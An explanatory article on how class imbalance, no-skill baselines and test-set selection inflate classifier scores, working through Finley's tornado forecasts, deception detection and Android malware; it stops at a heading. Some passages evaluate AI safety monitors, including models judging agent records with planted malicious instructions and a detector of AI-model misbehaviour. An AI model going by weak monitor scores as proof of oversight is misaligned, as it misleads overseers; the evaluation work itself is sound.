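# Class Imbalance, Sample Selection and Inflated Scores in Machine Learning Papers

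## What do accuracy and recall measure, and when does accuracy mislead?

Classification is the task of sorting cases into classes, such as files into malware and harmless, or patients into those with a disease and those without. In machine learning, a classifier is a program that learns to do this from labelled examples. Researchers then run it on a test set, which consists of other labelled examples that they kept out of training. They mostly publish a few scores from that run, which other researchers use to judge how good the method is.

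The scores depend on the test set as well as on the classifier. The positive class is the one the classifier has to find, usually the rarer one. Its share of all cases is the prevalence, or base rate, written π. Data have a class imbalance when positive and negative cases differ greatly in number. If the positives are rare, a classifier that finds almost none of them can still get nearly every case right. Meteorologists ran into this problem in 1884.

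### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains favoured tornadoes. Finley published the results that July, with between 94% and 99% of forecasts correct in every period. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the dispute that followed, pooled all 2,803 forecasts into one table:

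| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 (true positives, or hits) | 72 (false positives, or false alarms) | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 (false negatives, or misses) | 2,680 (true negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

A table of this kind is a confusion matrix. Tornadoes are the positive class here, and π is 51/2,803, or 1.8%.

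Finley relied on about 800 reporting stations and admitted that their reports were incomplete, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody saw. He forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as the stations reported, and Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, attributes this mostly to the sparse network of observers.

### The measures, worked out

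The four cells are true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). Every measure below is calculated from these four counts.

| Measure | What it is | Formula | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases classified correctly | (TP + TN) / all cases | 96.6% |
| Recall (sensitivity, true positive rate) | Share of positive cases that the classifier finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 54.9% |
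| Specificity | Share of negative cases classified as negative | TN / (TN + FP) | 97.4% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that really are positive | TP / (TP + FP) | 28.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of recall and specificity | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 76.1% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.37 |
| MCC (Matthews correlation coefficient) | Correlation between predicted and true labels | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TN+FN)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)] | 0.38 |

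Finley reported accuracy. Recall was much lower, because 23 of the 51 tornadoes occurred after a forecast of "no tornado". Precision was lower still, because 72 of the 100 alarms were false. The false positive rate, which is one minus specificity, is easy to confuse with that 72%, but it is the share of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado that had a false alarm, here 2.6%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays closer to the smaller of the two than an ordinary average would (0.37 here, against 0.41). Its formula leaves out true negatives, so F1 would be the same if Finley had correctly forecast two million quiet districts instead of 2,680. MCC uses all four cells of the table. It runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing, and is undefined when a row or column adds up to zero.

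Some of these measures change with prevalence even when the classifier performs the same on each class. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, sorted 22 measures by whether they change in this way and checked the results numerically. Accuracy, precision, F1 and MCC change, while recall, specificity and balanced accuracy do not.

Two further measures, AUROC and AUPRC, need more than the four counts. Most modern classifiers give each case a score, and their users choose a threshold above which a score counts as "positive". A lower threshold catches more positives but raises more false alarms, so each threshold yields its own confusion matrix. Plotting recall against the false positive rate over all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher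 score than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC (also written PR-AUC) is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. Neither precision nor recall counts true negatives, so many false alarms lower AUPRC no matter how many negatives the classifier gets right. Finley forecast only yes or no, without scores, so neither curve can be drawn for his forecasts.

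### Gilbert's reply

Two months after Finley's paper, Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, replied in the same journal. In the opening of the reply, which Halbert (2021) transcribes in *Finley's Tornado Predictions*, Gilbert is polite about the forecasting but bluntly criticizes the arithmetic. Anyone can match or beat Finley's success rate without looking at a weather map by forecasting "no tornado" for every district and period. On the pooled table, that rule is right 2,752 times out of 2,803, or 98.2%.

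An earlier letter to *Science*, signed only "G", made the same complaint. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G was Gilbert but found no proof. G argued that the worth of an expert's forecasts lies in how much they improve on those of "the man who knows nothing of the subject".

A modern paper would call that man's score a no-skill baseline, the score of a rule that ignores its input. The usual example is always predicting the most common class. Another is drawing forecasts at random. Stephenson calculated that random forecasts with 100 tornado alarms, the number Finley issued, would have been about 94.8% accurate, close to Finley's 96.6%.

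The reason lies in a second way of writing accuracy:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity

With π at 1.8%, recall has less than 2% of the weight in accuracy. If Finley had missed all 51 tornadoes and kept the same specificity, accuracy would have fallen by one percentage point.

Each true alarm removes one error that the rule "never a tornado" would make, and each false alarm adds a new error. A classifier therefore has higher accuracy than this rule only when its true alarms outnumber its false alarms, that is, when its precision is above 50%. Finley had 28 true alarms and 72 false alarms, so he made 95 errors in all, while the rule would have made 51.

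Never forecasting a tornado does produce fewer mistakes than Finley's forecasts did, so the Signal Corps would have done better to issue no alarms if a missed tornado and a false alarm did equal harm. They do not, and Nichols argued as early as 1890, in a paper that Murphy summarises, that the more an event matters, the smaller the probability that justifies a warning. Finley's alarms avoided 28 misses but added 72 false alarms, so they were worthwhile if a miss did more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm, which seems a safe assumption for tornadoes. Accuracy is a fair summary when the two kinds of error do about equal harm and the reader knows what always predicting the most common class would score. Under class imbalance, published claims often meet neither condition.

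Accuracy can also rise when a forecaster gets worse. Stephenson imagined Finley tossing a coin for each tornado alarm and withdrawing about half of them at random. Recall would drop from 54.9% to 27.5%, but accuracy would rise from 96.6% to 97.4%.

### Three corrections from the 1880s

Gilbert, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the mathematician Myrick Doolittle each proposed a replacement for accuracy within six months of Finley's paper. Applied to the same 2,803 forecasts, their measures gave scores of 0.216, 0.523 and 0.142 respectively.

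Gilbert began by leaving the true negatives out. Hits divided by hits, false alarms and misses together give 28/123, or 0.228. Some of those hits would have come by luck, however. A forecaster who issues 100 alarms at random, when tornadoes turn up 1.8% of the time, should expect 1.82 hits. Taking that number off both the top and the bottom gives (28 − 1.82)/(123 − 1.82) = 0.216. (Both versions now circulate under Gilbert's name. Stephenson, for one, prints 0.228 as the "Gilbert skill score".)

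Peirce started from a thought experiment. Suppose that an infallible witness answers a share *i* of the questions, and that an ignorant one answers the rest, saying "tornado" at some fixed rate *j* whatever the weather. Then:

recall = *i* + (1 − *i*) × *j*

false positive rate = (1 − *i*) × *j*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *i* = recall − false positive rate, which for Finley is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. His table is what one would expect if an oracle had made 52% of the forecasts and the rest had come from a know-nothing who predicted a tornado about one time in eighteen.

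Peirce's measure is balanced accuracy on a different scale. The false positive rate is 1 − specificity, so *i* = recall + specificity − 1. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity, so *i* = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, which here is 2 × 0.7614 − 1 = 0.523. Beh points out that *i* is identical to the J index that Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests. Others call it informedness or the true skill statistic, and *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for checking "LLM judges", language models that grade the output of other models.

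One weakness of Peirce's measure, which Stephenson notes, is that false alarms hardly affect it when true negatives are plentiful. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, Peirce's measure would have fallen only from 0.523 to 0.497 and balanced accuracy from 76.1% to 74.8%, while precision would have fallen from 28% to 16%.

Doolittle wanted credit to depend on the alarms as well as on the tornadoes, and multiplied two differences. One is Peirce's, recall minus the false positive rate. The other compares how often a tornado followed each kind of forecast: 28% of the time after "tornado", 0.9% after "no tornado". The product is 0.523 × 0.271 = 0.142. Written out in counts, the two factors are

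(TP·TN − FP·FN) / [(TP+FN)(TN+FP)]

and

(TP·TN − FP·FN) / [(TP+FP)(TN+FN)].

Their product is the square of the MCC. Finley's MCC is 0.377, and 0.377² = 0.142. Squaring loses the sign, so a forecaster who was wrong every time would get 1 on Doolittle's score and −1 on MCC. In the doubled-false-alarm example, MCC drops from 0.38 to 0.28, a much larger fall than that of balanced accuracy.

All three corrected figures are well above zero, the score expected by chance. Stephenson estimates a standard error of 0.069 for Peirce's 0.523, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Finley could forecast tornadoes to some degree, with 28 hits where random alarms would have produced about two. His 96.6% accuracy was not evidence of this, because a forecaster with no ability could score higher.

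In 1888 Doolittle corrected Finley's accuracy for chance and got 0.355, but remarked that such corrections merely made the worthlessness of the figure "less apparent". The German climatologist Wladimir Köppen went further in 1893. He denied that any single number was adequate and instead reported how often each kind of forecast had come true. Per-class reporting, which gives separate results for each class instead of one pooled figure, keeps something of this approach.

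### Two questions to put to any score

Gilbert's objection still applies, because a reader can ask of any published result what a rule that ignores its input would have scored. In *A Benchmark Dataset for Tornado Detection and Prediction*, Veillette, Kurdzo and colleagues (2024) assembled 203,133 radar samples of storms, about 6.8% of which showed confirmed tornadoes, and tested several detectors on a held-out part. A rule that always predicts "No Tornado" was 93.7% accurate. The detection algorithm then used on US weather radars was 92.6% accurate, less than that rule, as Finley's forecasts had been. The best neural network reached 95.0% at its most favourable threshold, only 1.3 points above the rule. Its AUROC of 0.874 and AUPRC of 0.529, against 0.5 and 0.063 for the rule, give a much better idea of what it had learned. Rules that ignore their input can also score well on other measures,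 especially recall, since always predicting a tornado finds every one.

The other question is whether the test cases resemble the cases the claim is about. Veillette and colleagues also report Gilbert's uncorrected ratio, now called the critical success index, and the operational algorithm scores 0.200, below Finley's 0.228. This doesn't show that Finley did better, because he was forecasting hours ahead for whole districts, while the algorithm was judging radar images of storms that the researchers had picked. The choice of storms can change a score considerably. The same network had an AUROC of 0.921 when the non-tornadic test cases were only ordinary storms, and 0.793 when they were only storms for which a forecaster had issued a false tornado warning.

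Sample selection bias is error that arises when the cases tested differ systematically from the cases a claim is about. One form of it is a changed class mix. *Predicting Tornadoes days ahead with Machine Learning* (2022) used a test set of 110 tornadic and 90 non-tornadic events, so tornado prevalence was 55%, compared with 1.8% in Finley's data. Selection bias can also occur when the class mix is realistic, if the test set includes only negatives that are easy to classify.

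## How high can a rule that ignores its input score?

Always forecasting "no tornado" would have been 98.2% accurate on Finley's data. Every other measure also has a no-skill score, and for several of them it depends on the prevalence π. A published F1 of 0.70 can be a good result or worse than a rule that ignores its input would score, depending on π.

### Deriving the no-skill scores

Take a rule that flags a share *q* of all cases as positive and picks them blindly. Always answering "positive" means *q* = 1, always answering "negative" means *q* = 0, and tossing a coin means *q* = 0.5. A blind rule flags the same share of the positives as of the negatives, so its recall is *q*, its false positive rate is also *q*, and its specificity is 1 − *q*. The cases it flags are a random sample of the data, so a share π of them are positive, and its precision is π. The other no-skill scores follow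 (as averages, if the rule guesses at random):

- Accuracy is π*q* + (1 − π)(1 − *q*). This is a straight line in *q*, so the maximum is at one end: π for "always positive" or 1 − π for "always negative", whichever is larger.
- F1 is 2π*q*/(π + *q*), which rises with *q*. The maximum is 2π/(1 + π), for "always positive".
- Balanced accuracy is (*q* + 1 − *q*)/2, which is 0.5 for every *q*.
- MCC is 0, because its numerator, TP·TN − FP·FN, works out at π*q*(1 − π)(1 − *q*) minus the same product. For a constant rule (*q* of 0 or 1) MCC is undefined, and the software library scikit-learn returns 0, as Baygin and colleagues point out.
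- AUROC is 0.5, because recall equals the false positive rate at every threshold.
- AUPRC is about π, because precision is π at every level of recall.

| Measure | No-skill rule | π = 50% | π = 10% | π = 1% | π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Always the commoner class | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Recall | Always positive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | Any rule that flags something | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
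| F1 | Always positive | 0.667 | 0.182 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| AUPRC | Random ranking | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Balanced accuracy | Any | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | Any | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MCC | Random guessing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AUPRC line includes "about" because a random ranking averages somewhat more than π in small test sets. With one positive and one negative case, the positive comes first half the time (score 1) and second half the time (score 0.5), so the average is 0.75 rather than 0.5. The excess shrinks quickly as the test set grows, and Baygin and colleagues got 0.512 with 100 positives among 200 cases.

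The no-skill F1 in this table falls as positives get rarer, but it is high when positives are common. If 90% of the test cases are positive, flagging everything gets an F1 of 0.947. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a detector of misbehaviour by AI models on many benchmarks. Four of them have 70% to 94% positives, so flagging every item gets an F1 of 0.82 to 0.97. One of the four has 27 negatives among 150 items. The detector's F1 there was 0.640 at the default threshold of 0.5. Fitting the threshold to labelled examples raised it to 0.901, the same score as flagging all 150 items.

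Researchers who report a no-skill F1 may choose a weak one. *MoVa* (2025), a study of classifying moral values in text, uses a rule that guesses "positive" as often as positives occur. With *q* = π, the formula above gives an F1 of π, so the baseline for the label "liberty", which 19.2% of the texts carry, is 0.192. Labelling every text positive would score 0.323. A classifier with an F1 of 0.30 would therefore be well above the study's baseline but still score lower than a rule that ignores the text.

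### R-Judge: a safety benchmark where "always unsafe" does well

*R-Judge* is a benchmark of 569 records of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by using tools. People labeled each record safe or unsafe, and 11 language models then judged the same records. Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) ranked the models by F1 with "unsafe" as the positive class, and 52.7% of the records were unsafe.

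For comparison, the paper gives the score of a coin toss, 0.513. GPT-4o, the best model, scored 0.745, and three others beat the coin toss with 0.610, 0.548 and 0.537. Always answering "unsafe" would have scored 0.690, higher than every model except GPT-4o.

Two of the weaker models that Yuan and colleagues tested had very different F1 scores on the records with planted malicious instructions, though neither could really tell safe cases from unsafe ones. Llama-2-7b-chat caught 91.5% of the unsafe cases but recognised only 7.5% of the safe ones, giving a balanced accuracy of 49.5% and an F1 of 0.630. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 caught 15.5% of the unsafe cases and recognised 91.1% of the safe ones, giving a balanced accuracy of 53.3% and an F1 of 0.248. Most of the gap in F1 comes from how readily each model answered "unsafe".

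Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited the benchmark with newer models, released in 2024 and 2025 but since overtaken. The published files contain 571 records rather than 569, and 301 of them are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" again gets an F1 score of 0.690. Of the 21 models that gave usable answers, five scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. Always answering "unsafe" gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

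Models with nearly the same F1, close to the baseline, can also perform very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, the most of any model, and had an F1 of 0.702, which is 0.012 above the score for giving every record the same answer. Llama-3.1-8B recognised 4% of them, but the rates that Wang and colleagues publish imply an F1 of about 0.70 for it as well. Balanced accuracy was 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B.

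The five models below the baseline did miss many unsafe records, which is a serious fault in a safety monitor. But a monitor that flags everything is no use either, and F1 alone cannot distinguish the two failures. Class imbalance has almost nothing to do with this, since the benchmark is close to an even split, and a rule that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of two thirds on a perfectly even one. *RiskCueBench* (2026), which tests whether video models can anticipate danger, reports the F1 of an always-"risk" rule for each kind of video, and several of the models it tests do not exceed it.

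### Does imbalance always inflate scores?

The usual warning is that class imbalance inflates scores. Research on automated lie detection supports only part of it. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of attempts to tell lies from truthful statements by their wording. They pooled the accuracies of 3,653 models, tested on 97 datasets, and estimated how accuracy varies with the share of the larger class. Their fitted equation is

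ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = 1.07 + 1.40 × (majority share − 0.5)

and it gives these predictions:

| Share of the larger class | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy of the majority rule | Share of the majority rule's errors that the typical model removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.4% | 50% | 49% |
| 60% | 77.0% | 60% | 43% |
| 80% | 81.6% | 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 83.6% | 90% | −64% |

Accuracy rises by only 9 points as imbalance increases, while the majority rule gains 40. Above a majority share of about 82%, the typical published detector makes more errors than a rule that gives everybody the same answer. The second column alone is therefore misleading, because the detectors on the most skewed data look best there. Loconte and colleagues conclude that the models "underexploit" class imbalance.

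Class imbalance does not automatically raise accuracy. Accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity, weighted by class size, so a detector that is right about 74% of the lies and 74% of the truthful statements has an accuracy of 74% at any class mix. A detector's accuracy rises with imbalance only if it does better on the larger class. Other measures can fall as imbalance grows. In one of Baygin and colleagues' calculations, recall stays at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90 while prevalence falls from 50% to 0.1%. Accuracy rises from 0.850 to 0.900, but F1 drops from 0.842 to 0.016 and MCC from 0.704 to 0.074.

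Class imbalance raises the accuracy of a rule that always predicts the majority class. Whether it raises a particular classifier's score depends on the classifier and the measure. A paper can therefore mislead by reporting a high accuracy that this rule would match, or by comparing an F1 score from a balanced test set with one from a skewed test set.

The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about any single detector. Real differences between studies, rather than chance, account for 99.6% of the variation in its results, and it compares different detectors on different datasets rather than the same detector at several class mixes. The 83.6% is a point on a fitted curve, and some detectors on skewed data may well beat the majority rule. A detector can also be useful even if it is less accurate than that rule, as Finley's forecasts showed. Researchers may have tuned their detectors to catch lies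 and accepted the extra false alarms.

### Micro, macro and weighted averages

With three or more classes, each class has its own precision, recall and F1, which treat that class as positive and all the others as negative. Papers usually average these scores in one of three ways. A micro average pools the counts from all classes before calculating the score. A macro average is the plain mean of the class scores. A weighted average is the mean of the class scores weighted by the number of cases in each class.

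Baygin and colleagues give scores for a made-up classifier on 1,000 cases, of which 800 belong to class A, 150 to B and 50 to C. These counts reproduce their scores:

| Class | Cases | Predictions of this class | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 810 | 760 | 0.938 | 0.950 | 0.944 |
| B | 150 | 150 | 110 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.444 |

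Accuracy is 890/1,000, or 0.890. Micro precision divides the correct predictions by all predictions, and micro recall divides them by all cases. Each case gets exactly one prediction, so both denominators are 1,000 and both scores are 0.890. Micro F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is also 0.890. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) derives this equality in general, and *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that it holds because each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another.

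Weighted recall is accuracy under yet another name. Class A contributes 0.8 × 0.950 = 0.76, B contributes 0.15 × 0.733 = 0.11 and C contributes 0.05 × 0.400 = 0.02, which again makes 0.89. The class size in the weight cancels the class size in the denominator of recall. A results table with columns for accuracy, weighted recall and micro F1 therefore prints one number three times, and a reader may take it for three separate successes. (The identities fail when a case can carry several labels at once.)

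Two no-skill rules put the averages in perspective. One always answers "A", and the other guesses each class as often as it occurs.

| Average | Classifier | Always "A" | Guessing by class share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, micro F1, weighted recall | 0.890 | 0.800 | 0.665 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.888 | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| Macro recall | 0.694 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Macro F1 | 0.707 | 0.296 | 0.333 |

Guessing each class at random, with probability equal to its share of the data, gives that class an F1 equal to its share, as with two classes. Weighted F1 is then the sum of the squared shares, 0.64 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.665. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), on detecting distorted thinking in text, calculates such a baseline for every dataset and reports how far a model scores above it. Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the shares, or one divided by the number of classes.

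If the classifier labelled all 20 class C cases as A, accuracy would fall only from 0.890 to 0.870, but macro recall would fall from 0.694 to 0.561. Macro averages therefore do not hide small classes. They are noisier, though, because one more correct answer in class C raises macro recall 16 times as much as one more in class A. A macro average also doesn't show which class is failing, so the per-class figures are still necessary.

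A replication in building science shows how much the choice of metric can matter. Quintana and colleagues grouped people with similar preferences to predict whether office workers wanted it cooler, warmer or unchanged. They reported median micro F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.72 and improvements over a general model. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026), which Quintana co-authored, repeated the work on one of the original datasets, with 20 people, and on a new one with 72. Always predicting the most common answer did as well as the grouped models on micro F1, and every grouped model had a lower median macro F1 than random guessing from the estimated class shares. The replication also found faults in the original set-up besides the metric, including leakage and too little data on the rarer answers.

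A no-skill rule, which ignores its input, can score well above zero on macro F1. In *CHD-Bench* (2026), models diagnose heart defects from scans, and a patient can have several defects at once. One no-skill rule reaches a macro F1 of 0.20 on this task because some defects are common. Three of the general-purpose models tested scored between 0.18 and 0.23. Four specialised medical models scored below a second no-skill rule, which guesses each defect at its prevalence. The three closed-weight models and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat both rules in every group of patients.

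### When even the best classifier barely beats the majority rule

A classifier that fails to beat the majority rule may still be well built. In *Severe Class Imbalance*, Drummond and Holte (2005) asked how much better than that rule any classifier could be. They compared the rule with the Bayes optimal classifier, which uses the exact probability that each case is positive and so makes the fewest errors possible. In their main example, each case has one measurement, and its values form two overlapping bell curves, one for each class.

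They set the overlap between the classes so that the best classifier has a 10% error rate when the classes are equally common. The majority rule's error rate is then 50%, so the classifier removes four fifths of the errors. It removes only about half of them with 10 negatives for every positive, and about a quarter with 50. The classifier's accuracy is about 95.5% at 10 to 1, against 90.9% for the majority rule, and 98.6% against 98.0% at 50 to 1. For two harder problems, where the best classifier removes half or a fifth of the errors when the classes are balanced, its advantage has almost vanished at 20 to 1.

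This happens because, as with Finley's alarms, a flag has to be right more than half the time to reduce errors. When positives are rare, few measurements are extreme enough to meet that condition, so the best classifier leaves most of the doubtful cases unflagged. In the example, it finds about 65% of the positives when negatives outnumber them 10 to 1, and about 40% at 50 to 1.

The advantage can disappear at about 8 to 1 if the two curves have fatter tails than the bell curve, so that extreme values are more common in both classes. Practical algorithms also fall short of the optimum. Even on the easiest problem, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, removed only a tenth of the errors at 50 to 1 and did worse than the majority rule beyond 100 to 1.

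The exception is a problem where a large part of each class lies in a region with no cases of the other class. The advantage then survives any imbalance. Drummond and Holte used a decision-tree program to look for such regions in ten standard datasets and found them throughout only one, a set of chess endgames. Their check was informal and used small datasets from the 1990s, and models with richer inputs may separate classes far better. But no algorithm can remove errors caused by real overlap between the classes, which is why they doubted that better algorithms would solve the problem.

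Their argument is about errors or costs, so it weakens when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. With 100 negatives for every positive, a miss would have to cost about 100 times as much as a false alarm to make the problem equivalent to a balanced one. When the difference in cost is smaller than that, they suggest redefining the task. One of them had worked on predicting wheel failures on trains. Predicting which car will have a failure, rather than which wheel will fail, keeps most of the benefit and makes positives much less rare.

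Under severe imbalance, half a percentage point of accuracy above the majority rule may be most of the achievable gain. Authors who report removing nearly all of that rule's errors at a class ratio of 50 to 1 are implying that their classes hardly overlap. That may be true of the problem in general, or only of the cases they chose to test.

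## What happens to a score when the test set has the wrong class mix?

Because positives are often scarce, researchers commonly build a test set by collecting as many as possible and adding a similar number of negatives. About half of the test cases are then positive, even if only one case in a hundred or a thousand is positive where people will use the classifier. Precision, F1 and accuracy can all differ greatly between the two settings, even when the classifier's error rate on each class is the same.

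### One detector at three prevalences

Write *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Positives make up a share π of all cases and the detector flags *r* of them, so true alarms are π*r* of all cases. Negatives make up 1 − π and the detector flags *f* of them, so false alarms are (1 − π)*f*. Precision is the true alarms divided by all alarms:

precision = π*r* / [π*r* + (1 − π)*f*]

Accuracy is the same weighted mean of recall and specificity as in Finley's case, with specificity written as 1 − *f*:

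accuracy = π*r* + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)

F1 also counts the missed positives, which are π(1 − *r*) of all cases, and simplifies to:

F1 = 2π*r* / [π(1 + *r*) + (1 − π)*f*]

Take a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and run it on 100,000 cases:

| Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of "always negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
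| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% | 0.942 | 94.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 0.623 | 98.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 0.151 | 99.0% | 99.9% |

As positives become rarer, precision falls sharply because there are fewer true alarms and more false ones. Accuracy rises towards 99%, because specificity is 99% and recall is only 90%. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* points out that accuracy would fall if recall were higher than specificity. The accuracy of a rule that flags nothing rises faster than the detector's and overtakes it before prevalence falls to 1%.

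The same arithmetic is easier in odds. The odds that an alarm is true equal the odds that a case is positive times *r*/*f*. For this detector *r*/*f* is 90, so the odds are 90 to 1 with one negative per positive and 90 to 999 with 999 negatives per positive. Most alarms are true only if *r*/*f* is larger than the number of negatives per positive. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, that requires a false positive rate below 0.09%, or fewer than about one false alarm per 1,100 negatives.

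The base-rate fallacy is ignoring prevalence when judging what an alarm means. If a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, its alarms are nearly always right in the first row of the table, but eleven out of twelve are false in the last row. Someone who hears just the two rates may well assume that the alarms are nearly always right. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) note in *TESSERACT* that the usual example in computer security is intrusion detection, because most network traffic is harmless.

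### Android malware with 90% and with 10% malware

Pendlebury and colleagues were more interested in test sets that give misleading results whatever the measure. Papers on detecting malicious Android apps had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, and Pendlebury's team suspected two causes. Some test sets had a far higher share of malware than an app store does, and most researchers had split their data at random, so a classifier could train on apps newer than the ones it was tested on.

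To check, they drew 129,728 apps dated January 2014 to December 2016 from AndroZoo, a public archive. They kept malware at about 10% overall and between 8% and 12% in each month, which gave 12,735 malicious apps and 116,993 harmless ones. An app counted as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did. The 10% figure is a judgement, since estimates of the malware share among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

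They re-ran two well-known detectors. Drebin is a linear classifier that looks for particular items in an app's code, such as system functions and web addresses, and MaMaDroid models the order in which an app's functions call one another. Pendlebury and colleagues varied the class mix and the time order separately. For the random split they shuffled the apps into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. For the time-ordered split they trained on 2014 and tested on 2015 and 2016. They made the sets with 90% malware by throwing away harmless apps at random. The F1 scores were:

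| Malware share in training and test | Split | MaMaDroid | Drebin | Always "malware" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Random | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.947 |
| 90% | Time-ordered | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.947 |
| 10% | Random | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.182 |
| 10% | Time-ordered | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.182 |

MaMaDroid's F1 is 0.97 in the first row and 0.32 in the last. The first row resembles the conditions under which MaMaDroid's developers reported an F1 of up to 0.99, using 86% malware and a random split. When 90% of the apps are malware, a no-skill rule that labels every app as malware has an F1 of 0.947, so MaMaDroid's 0.97 is only about 0.02 higher, and Drebin's 0.94 in the second row is slightly lower.

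Correcting both the class mix and the time order lowers scores by far more than the two separate losses added together. MaMaDroid falls from 0.97 to 0.83 when only the class mix is corrected, and to 0.96 when only the time order is corrected. Correcting both lowers its score by 0.65, to 0.32. Correcting the time order therefore lowers the score by only 0.01 on the test set with 90% malware, but by 0.51 on the one with 10%. For Drebin, the separate losses are 0.07 and 0.04, and the joint loss is 0.40.

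Pendlebury and colleagues also scored a single MaMaDroid classifier, trained on apps from 2014 of which 90% were malware, on two later test sets. Its F1 was 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.30 when 10% were. Solving the F1 formula above with both scores gives a recall of about 97% and a false positive rate of about 50%. A detector that wrongly flags half of all harmless apps would be useless on a phone, but this one gets an F1 of 0.96 when 90% of the test apps are malware because there are so few harmless apps for it to flag.

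The class mix of the test set does not inflate every classifier's score, though. When trained on 10% malware instead, MaMaDroid had an F1 of 0.32 on the test set with 10% malware and 0.33 on the one with 90%. Those scores imply a recall of only about 20% and very few false alarms. Removing harmless apps from a test set can raise precision but not recall, and even with perfect precision F1 is only 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is recall, or 0.33 for a recall of 20%. A test set with too many positives inflates F1 only if the classifier also flags many apps as malware, as MaMaDroid does when trained on 90% malware.

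Time order matters because malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts some members of nearly every family into the training data, while in real use new families keep appearing. Of the three detectors that Pendlebury and colleagues compared, MaMaDroid had the highest F1 reported in the original papers. With a realistic class mix and time order, a deep-learning detector came first, with a monthly F1 averaging 0.64 over the two test years, ahead of Drebin at 0.58 and MaMaDroid at 0.32.

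The 0.32 is a harsh estimate in that nobody retrained the classifier during those two years, as a company selling it presumably would. But the score may also be inflated, because Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that only one to three antivirus engines flagged. These made up about 13% of the archive and are probably harder to classify. The 10% figure is for Android apps. Among programs that desktop users download, malware can be the majority, so a test set with mostly malware might be realistic there.

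Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) published an extended version of the study, also titled *TESSERACT*. They used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, again with about 10% malware, and trained on the 2014 apps and tested on those from the next four years. They dropped MaMaDroid because of its poor results and compared Drebin with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. Both had an F1 of 0.98 with 90% malware and a random split, but with 10% malware and a time-ordered split, Drebin's F1 was 0.47 and DeepDrebin's was 0.36.

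Correcting only the class mix again lowered the scores less, to 0.85 and 0.84. This time the effect of the time-ordered split was visible even on the skewed test set. With 90% malware, that split gave scores of 0.80 and 0.84, both well under the 0.947 for labelling everything malware. The neural network also lost its lead over the longer period. Its monthly F1 averaged 0.64 over the first two test years, compared with 0.61 for Drebin, but over all four years it averaged 0.49, compared with 0.50 for Drebin.

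### Stating the base rate: a proposal for deepfake defences

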